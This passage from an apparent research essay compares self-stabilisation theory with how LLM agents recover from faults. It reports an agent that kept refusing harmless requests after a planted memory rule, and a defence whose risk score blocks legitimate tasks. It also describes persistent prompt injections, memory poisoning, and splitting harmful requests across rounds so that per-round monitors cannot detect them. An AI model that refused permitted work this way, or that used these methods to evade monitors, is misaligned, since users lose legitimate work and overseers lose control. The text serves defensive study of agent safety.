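Now suppose the user asks the assistant to find a better supplier. What counts as acceptable depends on which suppliers exist, how they reply, and how the user would weigh price against reliability, which the user may not know until the offers arrive. Nobody could list every acceptable sequence in advance, or write a rule that settles every case. Comparing the run with a normal one doesn't solve this. In Kraishan's tests, two fault-free runs of the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and different end states may both be acceptable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal methods for agents, lists translating ordinary language into formal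 requirements as one of the field's open problems.

Legitimate states can be hard to write down even for tiny systems. *Automated Synthesis of Distributed Self-Stabilizing Protocols* (Faghih, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of another of Dijkstra's rings, in which each machine again holds 0, 1 or 2 but follows different rules. For three machines, the paper's formula for the legitimate states has four parts and simplifies to the condition that the first two numbers are equal or the third is not one more than the second (counting 0 as one more than 2). It is not at all obvious that this condition describes a ring with exactly one token.

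Faghih and colleagues avoid the problem by having the designer state the required behaviour instead. The designer specifies that there is always exactly one token and that every machine eventually gets it, and software works out the rules and the legitimate states. This works well when two short requirements capture everything the designer wants, which is rarely true of a request to an open-ended agent.

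Defining correctness only at certain points is more practical. DART does this at human-reviewed boundaries, and many benchmarks test only the final state. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly judges a shortened record of a run by whether the agent still completes its tasks, because different actions can complete the same task.

These checks leave much of an agent's behavior unexamined. A test that checks the calendar for the right meeting would pass an assistant that also forwarded the price list, unless the test covered outgoing mail. It would also pass an assistant that cancelled the meeting and then recreated it, even if the supplier had already made other plans. Reviewed boundaries can likewise miss what happens between one boundary and the next, and they are available only for tasks that people have mapped out. A guarantee based on such checks means only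 that the agent will pass them, which may be less than the user wanted.

### What if the faults never stop?

*Self-stabilizing Byzantine Fault-tolerant Repeated Reliable Broadcast* (2022) notes that a self-stabilising system has to meet its task's requirements only after it has recovered from the last transient fault. This is reasonable for a power surge or a scrambled message, but an attacker can keep causing new faults.

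Suppose an assistant always returns to its task within seven steps of the last injection, but another injection reaches it every five steps. The guarantee still holds, but the assistant may never return to its task. The attacker doesn't have to send anything new if the malicious email stays in the inbox and the assistant keeps opening it.

*Bounding the Impact of Unbounded Attacks in Stabilization* (2010) considers networks in which some machines behave maliciously forever. Under strict stabilisation, machines beyond a certain distance from the malicious ones eventually behave correctly, and the malicious machines never disturb them again. This guarantee is impossible for many tasks in which the right behaviour depends on the whole network. The paper therefore proposes a weaker guarantee, which limits how many times malicious machines can disturb the others.

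This might be useful for large groups of agents, where a harness can control which agents communicate with each other. A single agent has no obvious equivalent of distance, because text anywhere in its context can influence its next action. An operator could instead block the source of the injections or keep a warning about them.

### When stored instructions act as the program

Self-stabilisation also assumes that faults leave the program intact. Rickmann (2015), in *Topological Self-Stabilization with Name-Passing Process Calculi*, explains that a fault may corrupt a computer's working memory but not the read-only memory that holds its program. In Dijkstra's ring, a fault can change the machines' numbers but not the rules for updating them. If a fault altered machine 1's rule so that the machine never copied its neighbour's number, the token would get stuck there and the ring would never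 recover.

An agent's program is harder to separate from its state. The model's weights and the harness code normally stay the same during a task, but the agent's behaviour also depends on stored text. Chen and colleagues' study of attacks on agents' own files covers the instructions that define an agent's persona and policies, and the configuration that controls how it runs. The agent can often change these files itself.

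A false memory entry can therefore work like a change to the program. In *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of a popular agent that runs on the user's own computer, an attacker planted a made-up policy rule in the agent's memory. The agent then kept refusing harmless requests in later sessions, after the original input was gone.

We could keep the assumption by counting only the weights and harness code as the program and all stored text as state. But then the agent would have to recover from any stored text, including a rule that tells it to ignore corrections. Xu and colleagues' agents went back to a risky tool after the user had corrected them, which suggests that current agents may not recover even in simple cases.

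Another option is to protect some of the stored text as if it were program code. Yang and colleagues, who studied self-renewing injections, recommend treating memory as part of the trusted computing base, the components on which a system's security depends. They suggest keeping untrusted data apart from instructions, recording where each entry came from, and checking tool calls influenced by retrieved memories. But an agent also needs to learn, and the strongest file protections that Chen and colleagues tested blocked every attempted change, including the legitimate ones. A small set of protected rules alongside ordinary, restorable memories seems more workable, as long as the agent obeys the rules when a memory conflicts with them.

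### What if the monitor cannot see the error?

Dijkstra's ring recovers without detecting faults. Each machine follows the same rules whether or not a fault has occurred, and only has to read its neighbour's number correctly. Most recovery systems for agents do nothing until a tool, a monitor or a person reports a problem. If a monitor detects 60% of errors and the agent recovers from 90% of those, the system recovers from 54% overall, and better rollback could raise this to 60% at most.

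*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies this limit in agents that work unattended in a loop. After a person sets one goal, the agent repeatedly looks for work, does it, checks the result and saves what it has learned. Every defence the researchers know of covers one round at a time and then resets, but the agent's memory carries over. An attacker can therefore split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces and deliver them in different rounds.

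Let *V*₁, …, *V*ₙ be everything a monitor sees in *n* rounds, including any memories the agent recalls. Suppose these observations have exactly the same joint probabilities whether or not there is an attack. Wu and colleagues prove that

share of attacks detected = share of normal cases falsely flagged.

Such attacks give the monitor the same observations as normal cases, so any rule it applies must raise alarms at the same rate in both. To catch 90% of the attacks, it would have to raise a false alarm in 90% of normal cases, and a more capable monitor would do no better. The same reasoning applied to the operating system's view of changes to memory files.

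The condition is strict because the attack must leave no trace in the monitor's input. Wu and colleagues do not claim that their own test of a split-up request meets it. They propose giving the monitor evidence from outside the current round, such as a record that an operator has already rejected the same piece of work. If a check on that evidence is positive in every attack and never otherwise, detection is perfect. This is true almost by definition, and the hard part is finding such a check. Even a perfect check may raise the alarm only after the agent has done something irreversible.

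### Do guarantees for one round extend to a long loop?

A guarantee for each part of a system does not automatically cover the whole. Faghih and colleagues list poor composition among the drawbacks of self-stabilising systems, and the same problem arises when an agent repeats a fairly safe round many times. If a safeguard has a 5% chance of failing in each round, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, it has a 51% chance of failing at least once in 14 rounds.

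Real risk may not grow so steadily, because a safeguard that follows fixed rules will block the same attack every time. Wu and colleagues tested an existing safeguard that resets after each round. Attacks succeeded in 2.9% of cases within 5 rounds, 6.2% within 10 and 6.2% within 20. If the risk per round were constant, the 5-round rate would grow to about 11% within 20 rounds. All the successes in the longest test came in rounds 3 and 8, so the rate may have levelled off partly because of when the attacks were due to take effect.

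Carrying a risk score from one round to the next helps only if the score does not fade too quickly. In one experiment, suspicious evidence set the score to 0.8, and the system blocked a sensitive action while the score was at least 0.5. With no further evidence, the system multiplied the score by 0.7 each round, so it fell to 0.56 after one round and 0.39 after two. The attack never succeeded after a one-round wait, but it succeeded in 97% of cases after a two-round wait. When the score stayed at 0.8, the attack failed every time.

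Wu and colleagues built this permanent score into a system called LoopHarness, which also checks new work, detects tampering with memory, reviews each round's result and limits the number of suspicious irreversible actions. None of these safeguards resets between rounds. Their main theorem states that the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions is at most

*B* + *m* − 1 + *m* / *δ*.

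Here, *B* is the number of suspicious actions that triggers a stop, and *m* is the most irreversible actions the agent can take in one round. *δ* is the minimum chance that the reviewer notices a round containing an unauthorised action that breaks none of the operator's written rules. The theorem assumes that every irreversible action passes through one gate, that the count of suspicious actions never goes down, and that the loop stops as soon as the reviewer raises an alarm.

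The proof bounds the two kinds of unauthorised action separately. Actions that break a written rule add to the count, and the loop stops when the count reaches *B*, which it can exceed by at most *m* − 1. The reviewer takes at most 1/*δ* rounds on average to notice an unauthorised action of the other kind, and each of those rounds contains at most *m* actions.

If *B* is 3, *m* is 2 and *δ* is 0.5, the limit is 8 actions, however many rounds the loop runs. If *δ* is 0.05, the limit rises to 44. No experiment can establish *δ* for every possible history. Wu and colleagues tried 18 variations of their attacks, and the system countered at least 50.8% of the attempts in each, but they note that this does not measure *δ* directly.

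The main experiment used 1,000 attacked cases of ten rounds each, built from 200 simulated tasks. One attack altered the agent's stored memory during a simulated crash, and another resubmitted a task the agent had already completed. Attacks succeeded in 0.1% of cases with LoopHarness and in 88.4% to 97.6% with the other systems tested. Without an attack, LoopHarness completed 96.9% of the target tasks, compared with 97.4% for an agent with no defence.

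These results are less surprising than they look, because the researchers designed each of the five attacks to test a particular part of LoopHarness. When they removed that part, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time. The other systems mostly lacked the records they needed to detect a problem. The experiment shows that such records can stop attacks, but not how often they would stop one that nobody had planned for.

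LoopHarness also has no way to lower the permanent risk score once it is safe to do so. In a separate test where the attacker tried only to trigger the score, LoopHarness blocked at least one legitimate task in every case, while an undefended agent completed all the legitimate tasks. An attacker could therefore use the defence to stop the agent from doing legitimate work. Wu and colleagues suggest letting an authorised person clear the score for a specific purpose, but they have not tested this.

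The theorem extends a limit on harm from one round to a long loop, but it does not extend a guarantee of recovery. Some risk also comes from actions that the operator's rules allow but the operator did not intend. Reducing that risk requires a better definition of acceptable behaviour, and for an open-ended task that definition is the hardest part to supply.

### Where each assumption holds and fails

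| Assumption | Where it holds | How it fails for open-ended agents |
|---|---|---|
| People can check or reason about all the states | Small protocols and fixed workflows | There are too many contexts to check, and simplified states can hide important differences |
| Someone has defined correct behaviour | Token rings, and bookings with a clear final state | Nobody can list every acceptable way to meet an open-ended request, and tests cover only part of what matters |
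| Faults eventually stop | Brief outages and one-off mistakes | An attacker can keep sending injections, or one malicious email can stay in the inbox |
| Faults leave the program intact | Systems with fixed rules that stored data cannot change | Memories, instructions and settings shape later behaviour, and an attacker may be able to change them |
| The system can see the error | Explicit error messages and effects that appear in a trusted record | Silent failures and some attacks look the same as normal work |
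| A guarantee for one round covers a long loop | Limits on harm, if every irreversible action passes through one gate and the safeguards never reset | Most safeguards reset while memory carries over, and a limit on harm does not return the agent to its task |
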